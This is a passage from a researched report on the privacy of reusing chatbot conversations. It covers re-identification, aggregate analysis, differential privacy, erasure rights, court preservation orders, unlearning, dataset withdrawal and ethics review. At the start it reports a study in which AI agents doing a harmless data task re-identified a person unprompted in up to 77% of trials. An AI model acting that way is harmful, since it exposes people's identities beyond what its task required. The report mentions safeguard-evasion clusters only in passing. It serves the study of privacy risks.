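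Agents may even identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave three models pairs of small invented tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. The models had a harmless task, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 worked out who the shared person was in 77% of 60 trials, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced these figures to 7% and zero, but also made their work on the task somewhat worse. A team that uses agents to sort or clean conversations should instruct them to protect privacy.

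The models in these studies are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so the results probably understate what an intruder could do now. A published conversation also remains available as the tools improve. The EDPB recommends periodically checking whether data are still anonymous, but if they no longer are, a team can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

When Li told Anthropic about the matches, the company replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to be anonymous. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On this account, Anthropic was relying on consent rather than anonymity, which is reasonable if the participants understood this. Li doubts that they all did, because the interviewer had told the general workforce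 group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". For interviews after March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists according to the choices participants make during the session.

### Releasing only summaries

Aggregate analysis avoids many of these problems because nobody outside the company receives a conversation. Anthropic does this with Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a set of questions, such as "What task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The software counts multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, though Anthropic's appendix does not give the minimums.

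Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders designed their own studies with this tool. The partners were a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford lab interested in how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford used Claude.ai chats, and METR used sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Stanford found, for example, that over half the conversations involved consequential tasks, defined as work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

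The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic then ran the final versions on its own data, and its staff read every cluster description before passing it on. They altered or withheld 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, and dropped one Oxford question because its wording had probably produced misleading results. The altered clusters mostly described ways of getting around Claude's safeguards, so the percentages don't measure how often private details remained in the descriptions.

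Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify a user. They identified nobody, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because Claude's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. This exposed no one, since many unrelated people used the software, but a description could also keep a phrase that only a small group uses. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

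This is good evidence that outsiders cannot easily trace these summaries to individuals. Its main limitation is that Anthropic wrote the definition of a successful attack, which assumes an outsider with only public information. The definition doesn't cover a colleague who already suspects something, although a cluster broad enough to cover many users would tell that colleague little. Readers can also sometimes work out small numbers that the software suppressed. If Anthropic reports that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, anyone can infer that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes somebody.

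Anthropic started with personal data, so the anonymity of the results does not settle whether it should have asked users before Claude read their chats. The privacy argument for asking is weak when no person reads a conversation and only broad counts leave the company. But users may still want to be told. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, people cared more about not being informed than about identifying details, so removing those details is a poor substitute for telling people.

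### Why a summary cannot be a test item

A test needs something for the model to answer. The pilot's chat might end up in a cluster described as "users ask whether to report their own mistakes at work". That description contains no question and leaves out the drinks and the tanker. If a researcher turned it into a question, the new model would receive a general request and would not have to notice that a man who calls the evening uneventful may be about to take charge of another ship.

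Cluster descriptions are also interpretations. In an early check of the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. Anthropic also estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although each goes into only one cluster. Claude tends to describe problems in strong terms, so it may label a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". A researcher who doubts a description cannot check it against the chats. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, which is the purpose of replay.

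A benchmark team can still use summaries to decide what to write about. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic staff explaining how they used Clio to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. They looked at the topics of the conversations Clio had analysed, then hired people to write new examples and had models generate more, rather than training on the conversations themselves. A benchmark team could make test items the same way. If it knew only that users ask about mistakes at work, it could invent a nurse, a driver or a pilot without exposing a real one.

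### Synthetic conversations

Synthetic conversations protect people well if the writer sees only a broad topic, but less well if they come from a model trained on real chats, because the model may repeat what it learned. The EDPB warns that someone could discover facts about a person in the original data by questioning such a model or searching its synthetic output. A synthetic conversation that mentions a tanker, three drinks and Port Ellery could still identify the pilot.

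The realism of synthetic conversations is harder to judge. According to OpenAI, the traditional evaluations that GPT-5.2 easily recognised as tests consisted mainly of synthetic examples. But the two OpenAI names, SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench, are coding benchmarks, which don't resemble a worried message about work. The result may therefore exaggerate how easily a model would spot a careful imitation of an ordinary chat. A team could test this by mixing its synthetic items with real conversations and asking a model to tell them apart.

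The more serious weakness is that a company that invents 1,000 chats can learn how often its model fails in them, but not how often users start similar ones. It could try to match the mix to the size of each cluster, so that a topic with 4% of real use gets 4% of the items. But Anthropic cautions that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so the mix would depend partly on chance. Synthetic items are adequate for checking whether a model keeps information confidential and, as Petri's results suggest, probably for ranking models, but they are a weak basis for predicting that a failure will occur 15 times in 100,000 replies.

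### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces guesses about what an intruder knows with a mathematical guarantee. It applies to a procedure *M* that adds some randomness to its results. Take any two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other does not. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

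Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including the pilot's chat can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether he is in the data. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. The EDPB suggests a similar comparison for its No Inference test: run the analysis with and without one person's record, and see whether the conclusion about that person still follows.

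The method works well for the rates that replay produces. Suppose a grader flags 15 replies in 100,000. To get an ε of 1, the company can add random noise that typically shifts the count by one or two. A count of 15 would already vary by chance by about four from one sample to another, so the noise hardly affects the accuracy. This assumes that each user contributes one conversation and each reply counts towards only one kind of misbehaviour. If a person could affect 20 counts, the same guarantee would require 20 times as much noise, which would typically be larger than the count of 15 itself. Noise would also stop people from using subtraction to work out a suppressed figure in Anthropic's clusters.

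Differential privacy is much less useful for the conversations themselves, because nobody can add random noise to a sentence and keep it readable. A team can instead train a text generator under a differential privacy limit and publish its output. The limit applies to each person's influence on the generator, so common requests, such as those for recipes and cover letters, would survive, while details that only one person mentioned tend to disappear. The harbour pilot's dilemma would probably be lost, because the guarantee requires the output to be nearly the same whether or not he ever wrote to the chatbot. A team that wants his case in its benchmark has to ask for his consent or write a fictional case instead.

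## What can a user take back after release?

Suppose Leila learns about the chat a year after Nadia wrote it and asks her to have it removed. Nadia agrees and writes to everyone who might hold a copy. She has a good chance of getting it deleted if the only copy is on the chatbot company's servers. Her chances are worse if the company has made the conversation into a test item or trained a model on it, and once strangers have downloaded it, nobody can promise her that every copy is gone.

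### A chat on the provider's servers

OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase a deleted chat within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Can you delete data sent via Claude?*. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation does not change how long OpenAI keeps it. Anthropic also leaves deleted conversations out of future training.

The biggest gap is OpenAI's exception for chats it has already de-identified. Replay uses such chats, so if Nadia deletes the original, a copy without her name remains.

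A user can also turn off the training setting, but the effect differs between the two companies. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* says the company will then stop using both stored and new chats in future training runs. ChatGPT's opt-out applies to new conversations, so Nadia would do better to delete the old one. She should save the text first, because she may need the exact words to help somebody find the other copies.

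### The right to erasure

If Nadia lives in the EU, Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure. A company must delete her personal data if it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for, or if it used the data unlawfully. It must also delete the data if she withdraws the consent it relied on and it has no other legal basis, or if she successfully objects to its reliance on legitimate interests. The company normally has a month to respond to her request.

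Withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses unlawful. A company that replayed Nadia's chat in March and deleted it in June can keep the failure rate it calculated in March, since no one can learn anything about her from that rate.

The right to erasure has several exceptions, including legal duties, legal claims and freedom of expression. The exception most relevant to benchmarks lets researchers refuse if erasure would probably make their research impossible or seriously impair it, and if they have suitable safeguards. OpenAI could hardly argue that losing one chat would seriously impair a study of 1.3 million chats. A university with a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items has a better argument, because other researchers need the same items to reproduce published scores. But a few withdrawals usually change those scores very little. The argument would be stronger if hundreds of people withdrew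 at once.

### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can override a company's promise to delete users' chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to build ChatGPT. The newspaper's lawyers wanted users' chats as evidence of how ChatGPT used those articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats.

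The order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to most API users, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. A user covered by the order who deleted a chat that summer would have seen it disappear from their account, but OpenAI kept it in a separate, locked store.

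The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the news organisations had listed. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was holding data from April to September of that year, and that only a small legal and security team could see it. The period probably starts before the preservation order because chats that users deleted in late April were still within their 30 days.

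The news organisations also wanted to read chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and by July 2025 they were asking for 120 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI then offered a de-identified sample of 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, because even unrelated chats might bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was lawful.

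District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought the smaller sample, the de-identification and a protective order limiting the use of the evidence were enough. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded wiretaps, but Stein answered that ChatGPT users had given the company their words voluntarily. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least intrusive method. The chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so nearly all their writers had nothing to do with the dispute.

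OpenAI complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) described these logs as recently discovered and reported that the parties still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy.

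The preservation of new chats has therefore ended, but the lawsuit continues. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The motion accuses the company of deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). On November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

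Other companies face the same pressure. OpenAI notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million users' conversations in a separate case. A company or university that stores chats for testing should therefore tell people that a court could delay deletion. The best protection is to delete test data on a short, fixed schedule, since lawyers can't obtain chats that no longer exist. The schedule has to be in place before a lawsuit is expected, because deleting chats after that point can be misconduct.

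### A private test set

Removing a chat from a private test set is technically simple. The team deletes the item, any backups, the replies each model wrote to it, and the grader's notes, leaving only the counts. The replies and notes are deleted because a helpful answer to Nadia will probably mention her sister's illness, and the notes may quote it.

Finding the item is harder. If the team removed the account link during de-identification, it has no direct way to connect Nadia's request with item 417. It could search for her exact words, but by then she may have deleted her copy and the company may have erased the original. A better system would send her deletion request to the test team before erasing the original. This requires a private key that connects each item to its source, which makes the test set easier to trace back to users. The company should store that key away from the people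 who work with the items.

The companies' promises don't clearly cover what happens after a benchmark is released. Anthropic's rule about deleted chats applies to future training, and OpenAI's exception for de-identified copies seems to let it keep a test item made from a deleted chat. This gap matters most for benchmarks made of a fixed collection of difficult cases.

### A trained model

After training, a chat's influence is spread across the model's weights, so there is no record to delete. Anthropic tells users who turn off its training setting that their data will remain in models already trained and in any training run already started. On its page about personal data, Anthropic also warns people who ask for deletion that their rights over its training data "are limited" and that acting on a request can be complex.

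The certain way to remove a chat is to train the model again without it, which would be absurdly expensive for one person's request. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result more cheaply. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the dataset and *x* the chat. Training involves some chance, so *A*(*D*) can produce slightly different models each time. An unlearning method *U* is exact if

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *x*).

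In other words, nobody could tell from the resulting model whether the company had unlearned the chat or had never used it.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed one exact method in 2021. A developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines the models' answers. If Nadia's chat is in one of 20 parts, the developer retrains only that part's model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. The method suits simple classifiers much better than a large chatbot, which gets many of its abilities by training on all its data together.

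Most work on language models therefore uses approximate methods. A common one trains the model to assign a lower probability to the unwanted text, while training it on other text to preserve the rest of what it learned. In 2024 Maini and colleagues trained models on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the standard methods they tested worked well. The same year Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced how much of the text the models could repeat, but only one avoided leaving strong statistical signs of that text. Many also made the models worse at other tasks, and the methods worked poorly when removal requests came one after another.

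Unlearning can also be superficial. Zhang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the models still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When they stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had mostly hidden information that was still in the weights.

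These studies used models that were small by the standards of 2026, so they are a weak guide to what a leading company could now do. Their task was also harder than Nadia's, because the models had been trained intensively on the material. A model trained on a chat only once, among billions of other texts, usually can't reproduce it. But this also makes successful unlearning difficult to prove, because if the model couldn't reproduce the chat beforehand, its failure to do so afterwards isn't evidence that unlearning worked.

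Nadia should therefore assume that she can't take her chat back from an existing model. The promise to leave it out of future training helps her more, since companies replace their models every few months. That promise doesn't fully protect her, because a company may build the next model from the old one's weights or train it on the old one's answers. Training with differential privacy is more reliable than trying to remove a chat's influence later.

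### A public dataset

ShareLM's users can withdraw conversations by submitting a form with their random identifier, and the researchers leave those conversations out of later releases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn in their terms that uninstalling the plugin does not withdraw conversations. Leila could use the form herself to report a breach of her privacy, if she knew the chat existed. But the terms also warn that somebody has "very likely" already saved an old version of the dataset.

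WildChat's users have less to rely on if they want a chat removed. The consent notice allowed Ai2 to keep the data "as long as necessary", and without accounts, users would struggle to prove that they wrote the chat. Ai2 can still remove conversations, and in October 2024 it took out those that outside researchers had flagged for personal or sensitive information. People who had downloaded the earlier version still had those conversations unless they chose to replace their files.

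Under the GDPR, an organisation that has made personal data public and then has to erase them must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that the person has requested erasure. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If a university keeps a list of everyone who downloaded its dataset, it should write to them. If anyone could download the files anonymously, the university may be able to do little more than post a notice.

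A notice can also fail to cover the most important copy. WildBench's conversations were never in the public WildChat files, so a new version of WildChat would not remove Nadia's test item from WildBench. She would have to write to both teams.

### Copies and derived benchmarks

The best evidence on what happens after a dataset is withdrawn comes from image datasets. DukeMTMC contained surveillance video that researchers recorded in 2014 with eight cameras on Duke University's campus and shared internationally without the consent of the people in it. Duke took it down on June 2, 2019, after a newspaper investigation. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the dataset and others made from it remained free to download, and concludes that researchers have little control over a dataset once they have released it openly.

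In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan published a study of such datasets based on nearly 1,000 papers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarises their finding that two withdrawn datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M (a collection of celebrities' faces), were still widely available through file-sharing sites and as parts of other datasets. Researchers used them hundreds of times in published papers in the months after the withdrawals.

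Copies persist partly because people can share files without a central host. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that people were still downloading MS-Celeb-1M through Academic Torrents, a service where users pass files to one another. Derived datasets also tend to lose the original's warnings and documentation, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). A researcher who uses one may never learn that the original was withdrawn.

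Use of a released dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. The researchers may have missed some projects, because GitHub's own search found none of the four and they had to use Google instead. The count also leaves out companies and researchers who do not publish their code.

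Text datasets have followed a similar course. In August 2023, a website removed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies had used for training, after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. Copies continued to circulate. The ShareGPT conversations also remained available after the interface that had supplied them was gone.

These cases all involve whole datasets, and none shows what happens when one person withdraws one conversation. Withdrawing a single conversation should be easier in some ways. Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M because they needed it to compare their results with earlier ones, but nobody needs Nadia's chat in particular. Copies of her conversation would survive mainly because people don't update their files, and a clear notice can help with that. But a million chats fit easily on a laptop, so far more people can keep a copy than could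 store a large video collection.

### How much a withdrawal changes a score

Benchmark makers sometimes resist withdrawals because they want scores to stay comparable. The possible change is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of items that a model gets right and *w* the share that users withdraw. If the model got every withdrawn item wrong, it keeps all its correct answers in a smaller test, and its accuracy rises by

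*pw* / (1 − *w*).

If it got every withdrawn item right, its accuracy falls by

(1 − *p*)*w* / (1 − *w*).

These are the largest possible changes, provided that the model had at least that many wrong or right answers to lose.

If a model scores 80% on a 1,000-item benchmark and users withdraw 20 items it failed, its score rises by 1.63 points to 81.63% (800 of 980). If it had passed all 20, its score falls by 0.41 points to 79.59% (780 of 980). Withdrawals unrelated to the model's answers would typically move the score by about 0.2 points. A test of this size already has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of items, so the effect of 20 withdrawals on the score is a poor reason to refuse Nadia's request.

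Rankings are slightly more fragile. Suppose two models both score 80%, and the first passed all 20 withdrawn items while the second failed them all. The second model would lead by 2.04 percentage points after the withdrawal. This is unlikely, but a small lead on a public ranking may disappear in a new version. The team should keep every model's result on every item, without the text, so that it can recalculate old scores on the remaining 980 items without running the models again.

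Withdrawals do more damage to tests for rare failures. If a model fails in 15 of 100,000 replayed chats, 20 withdrawals could in theory remove all 15 and leave a measured failure rate of zero. Random withdrawals would almost never do this, but people will probably withdraw their most sensitive chats first, which could bias the rate just as refusals can. The company can keep the count from a test it has already run, so withdrawals affect only the results for models it later tests on the remaining chats.

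### Ways to make withdrawal work

Benchmark makers can prepare for withdrawals before they publish anything. The table compares five ways to do so.

| Remedy | Effect on copies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Versioned releases** | New downloads leave out withdrawn items; old copies remain | Scores from different versions are not directly comparable |
| **Gated access** | The publisher knows whom to contact, but can't check that they deleted anything | Somebody has to review requests, and fewer people can use the data |
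| **Removal list** | Anyone with an old copy can delete or skip the listed items | The list may draw attention to them |
| **Waiting period** | No copies exist until it ends | The data are older, and later regrets come too late |
| **Hosted evaluation** | The items stay on the host's server, where deletion works | Outsiders can't inspect the items, and the host has to run the tests |

At a minimum, the publisher should give each release a version number and a date, and researchers should give that number when they report a score. The publisher should also stop offering the old files. If somebody needs them to check a published result, the publisher can rerun the test privately with the original items, as long as the withdrawal allows it.

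A removal list can backfire, because someone with an old copy of the benchmark could use the list to find the conversations that people wanted to hide. Nadia's chat would then be easier to find than before she complained. Leaving out the list does not solve this, because anyone with both versions can compare them. A team could reduce the risk by also retiring some randomly chosen items with every release, so that a missing item does not show that anyone withdrew it.

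Gated access requires people to identify themselves and accept terms before they download a dataset. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described WildChat and the Chatbot Arena data as gated. The terms can contractually require downloaders to delete withdrawn items, and the publisher has their contact details. But *An Ethical Highlighter* notes that dataset makers can't enforce such terms once other people have the files. It recommends considering requests for sensitive data one at a time, which takes more work than using a form that accepts everyone.

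ShareLM waits 24 hours before publishing conversations, although users can skip the delay with a "Publish Now" button. A day is enough to catch a password or name pasted by mistake, but a few weeks would give Nadia time to reconsider or talk to her sister. Even a few weeks would not have helped in this case, because Leila found out a year later.

Hosted evaluation would have helped. Researchers send a model to the host, or let the host connect to it, and get back scores instead of conversations. If Nadia withdraws, the host deletes one file and runs the next test without it. But each time the host tests a commercial model through its API, the model's owner receives Nadia's message and may store it for a month or more, and the host can't delete that copy. The host should therefore use contracts that forbid storage, or run the models on its own machines where it can.

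## Do ethics boards review this work?

An ethics board suggested that Karnam and colleagues delete InVivoGPT's donated chats within three years of finishing the project. Researchers can easily meet such a condition if a board sets it before they collect any chats. But boards review only part of the academic work on chatbot conversations, and a company that tests its own models usually doesn't have to consult one.

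### How an American board decides

American ethics boards follow the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a federal regulation. The version described here took effect in July 2018 and appears in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. It normally doesn't cover tests that a company pays for itself. States can add their own rules, and Maryland requires research on people to follow the federal regulation regardless of who funds it.

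Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to turn conversations like Nadia's into a benchmark. The board first asks whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition includes testing and evaluation, so a published benchmark counts as research, though a check that only helps a company decide whether to release one model probably does not.

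The board then asks whether the project involves a human subject, meaning a living person whom the researchers interact with to get information or whose identifiable private information they use. Information is private if, for example, someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public. It is identifiable if the researchers can readily work out who the person is. This test is narrower than the one in the EDPB's draft guidelines, because a researcher in another state might have no easy way to identify Leila, even though her colleagues could.

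A human subject is a person the information is about, even if someone else supplied it, so Leila could be a subject in a study of Nadia's chats. Boards have overlooked this before. In 1999 a man opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter for a twin study, and found questions about his own medical history. Federal regulators later criticised the university's board for not considering whether relatives were subjects too.

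Research on human subjects may still be exempt. Researchers can use identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available, or if they record it in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone and don't contact or re-identify the people concerned. The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a project is exempt, but federal guidance recommends that researchers not decide for themselves.

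A project that isn't exempt needs review by an ethics board, which has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. For many low-risk projects, one experienced member can approve the work, but only the full board can reject it. The board weighs the risks to subjects against the likely benefits and checks how the researchers will protect privacy. It should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. For example, it could object that a user is recognisable in the benchmark, but not that the benchmark might help somebody build a more manipulative chatbot.

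### Waivers and broad consent

Researchers normally need informed consent for work that is not exempt. An ethics board can waive consent if the research carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and will not harm people's rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable data, the researchers must need it in that form. They should also give people more information afterwards where appropriate. A project that reuses identifiable chats from a service without accounts might qualify, since nobody could contact the writers. A data donation study would struggle to qualify because the researchers are already in touch with every donor.

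The Common Rule also allows broad consent, in which people agree in advance to the storage and reuse of their identifiable information in studies not yet planned. Researchers must describe the kinds of research, the information, who might receive it and how long it may be kept. Unless they will give people details of each study, they must also warn them that the studies might include some they would have refused. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that WildChat's users had to consent twice, and that the clearer of the two pop-ups asked them to agree that their data "may be published or shared". On its own, that sentence would fall well short of these requirements.

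If Nadia refuses broad consent, a board cannot later waive her consent for the same kind of use. Refusing therefore protects her more than opting out of model training, which may not keep her chat out of benchmarks.

### Three projects under the Common Rule

The table shows how these steps apply to a university benchmark built from WildChat, a study of donated chats, and a company's private replay of its users' conversations.

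| | WildChat benchmark | Data donation study | Company replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the Common Rule apply?** | Yes, with federal funding; otherwise it depends on university policy | Yes, with federal funding; otherwise it depends on university policy | Usually not |
| **Is it research?** | Yes | Yes | Yes if it aims at general knowledge; probably not if it only checks a product |
| **Is there a human subject?** | Doubtful for users, who agreed to publication; possible for people they describe | Yes | Yes if staff can readily identify people |
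| **Does an exemption apply?** | Yes, the data are public | Probably not, because researchers deal with the donors | Probably, if staff record no identifying details and leave people alone |
| **Is consent required?** | No | Yes, unless the board waives it | Not by the Common Rule |

Benchmarks built from WildChat are mostly exempt from full review because the data are already public. The exemption does not depend on how the data became public, so it would also cover ShareGPT conversations, even though those users never clearly agreed to research. If a user told a chatbot about her sister Leila's diagnosis, Leila would lose the protection of full review once the chat was online. In 2016, Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford criticised the exemption's assumption that public data pose little risk, because combining public datasets can reveal things that none of them shows alone.

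Extending the Common Rule to companies might change less than it seems, since research that replays de-identified chats would probably be exempt. A stricter definition of "identifiable" could matter more. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine that definition with re-identification experts at least every four years. AI agents can match a scientist to a redacted interview for under 50 cents, which is a good reason to tighten the definition.

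Canada's national policy for publicly funded universities is stricter on both points. Its 2022 edition exempts publicly accessible information only if people have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and Leila has one. Chats that researchers have stripped of names still need a board's review, though not consent. Researchers who reuse identifiable information without consent must respect any preferences people have already expressed about its use, so Nadia's opt-out could count. However, the policy doesn't require ethics review for studies done purely to improve an organisation's own services, and private companies generally don't have to follow it.

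### What recent papers report

Researchers who collect chats directly from people often report ethics board approval, as Karnam and colleagues did. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of what people think while using chatbots, also had IRB approval. Its consent form promised participants, "Your anonymity is assured", and said the researchers would receive none of their personal information. That promise is hard to keep when people can type whatever they like into a chat. A board that knew the research on re-identification might have asked for more cautious wording.

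An ethics board also reviewed the most sensitive recent project, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some logs came through a support organisation after it had removed identifying details, and relatives had shared some of the material. One participant had died by suicide. The Common Rule protects only living people, so that person no longer counted as a human subject, although relatives and friends named in the log still could.

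The researchers did not release the logs in full, but they later used them to build a benchmark, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). *DelusionEval* replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 of these users to test whether newer models would also encourage delusions. The researchers had IRB approval for this work too. After running software to remove identifying details, eight team members checked the selected passages by hand. They limited each passage to about 20 messages because they could not reliably de-identify longer ones, which made the test somewhat less realistic. In a separate analysis, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. They kept that longer material private.

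Even here, it is hard to tell what the board approved. The paper's ethics statement describes releasing reviewed excerpts under a data use agreement, but according to its list of limitations, the team is releasing code and no evaluation data. Elsewhere, the paper gives a public link for the data. A participant would have to ask the researchers whether strangers could read her words.

Researchers who reuse public chats are more likely to decide for themselves whether they need review. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) traces how WildChat users revised their requests for stories. The researchers concluded that they needed no IRB review because the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy and the team did not interact with them. That is a defensible reading of the Common Rule, but the team also linked chats that seemed to come from one person using several IP addresses. They did not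 try to identify anyone, and they paraphrased their examples. Still, a board might have asked who would receive the linked chats.

Other researchers discuss ethics without naming a board. *Trust No Bot* explains how WildChat's users consented and says the team told the dataset's maintainers about the sensitive examples it had found. That warning probably helped the people in the dataset more than an exemption would have. Asking a board is not necessarily burdensome, though. Before collecting any data for *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of public descriptions of role-playing chatbots, the researchers asked New York University's IRB, which judged the project exempt. They were as free to proceed as a team that exempts itself, but the decision was made by people with less stake in the outcome.

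Wang and colleagues used conversations collected under a protocol that had been "reviewed within our laboratory" for consent, payment and anonymisation. To pay participants, the collectors had to gather their names, phone numbers and bank details, which did not enter the research data. The review may have been thorough, but members of a laboratory have an interest in its projects going ahead, and a junior colleague may find it hard to tell a senior one to stop.

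Companies seldom disclose whether an ethics board reviewed their own tests. One exception is *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), an internal evaluation of customers' conversations conducted under a platform's existing user agreement. The researchers replaced names and removed phone numbers and locations, but they had no formal ethics review. They thought the work might have qualified for an exemption, but conceded that accepting terms of service is not informed consent to publication. The people in the transcripts included elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure, whom a board would probably have wanted to protect.

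These examples cannot show how common each practice is. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) cites a count in which 0.8% of papers on language technology mentioned IRB review, but many of the papers counted involved no human participants. It also cites a review of three conferences where about 10% of accepted papers used crowdworkers. Of those papers, 17% mentioned pay and fewer mentioned an IRB. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) also found low rates of reported review, consent and payment in papers that had collected new data from people. Neither source counts papers that reuse chatbot conversations separately, and there seems to be no systematic count of them.

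### Facebook and Zurich

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote very slightly gloomier posts themselves, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote very slightly more cheerful ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

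Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Each organisation had a reason not to seek approval for an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. In October 2014 Facebook announced new research guidelines, staff training and an internal review panel for sensitive projects.

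Replay is much less intrusive, because it doesn't change what users see. But university ethics boards can still have little to review when outside academics design the questions and a company runs them on its own chats. Anthropic's 2026 pilot divided the work this way, although the company added its own checks. A university can prevent this by reviewing the whole study whenever its staff help design it, even if they never receive a conversation.

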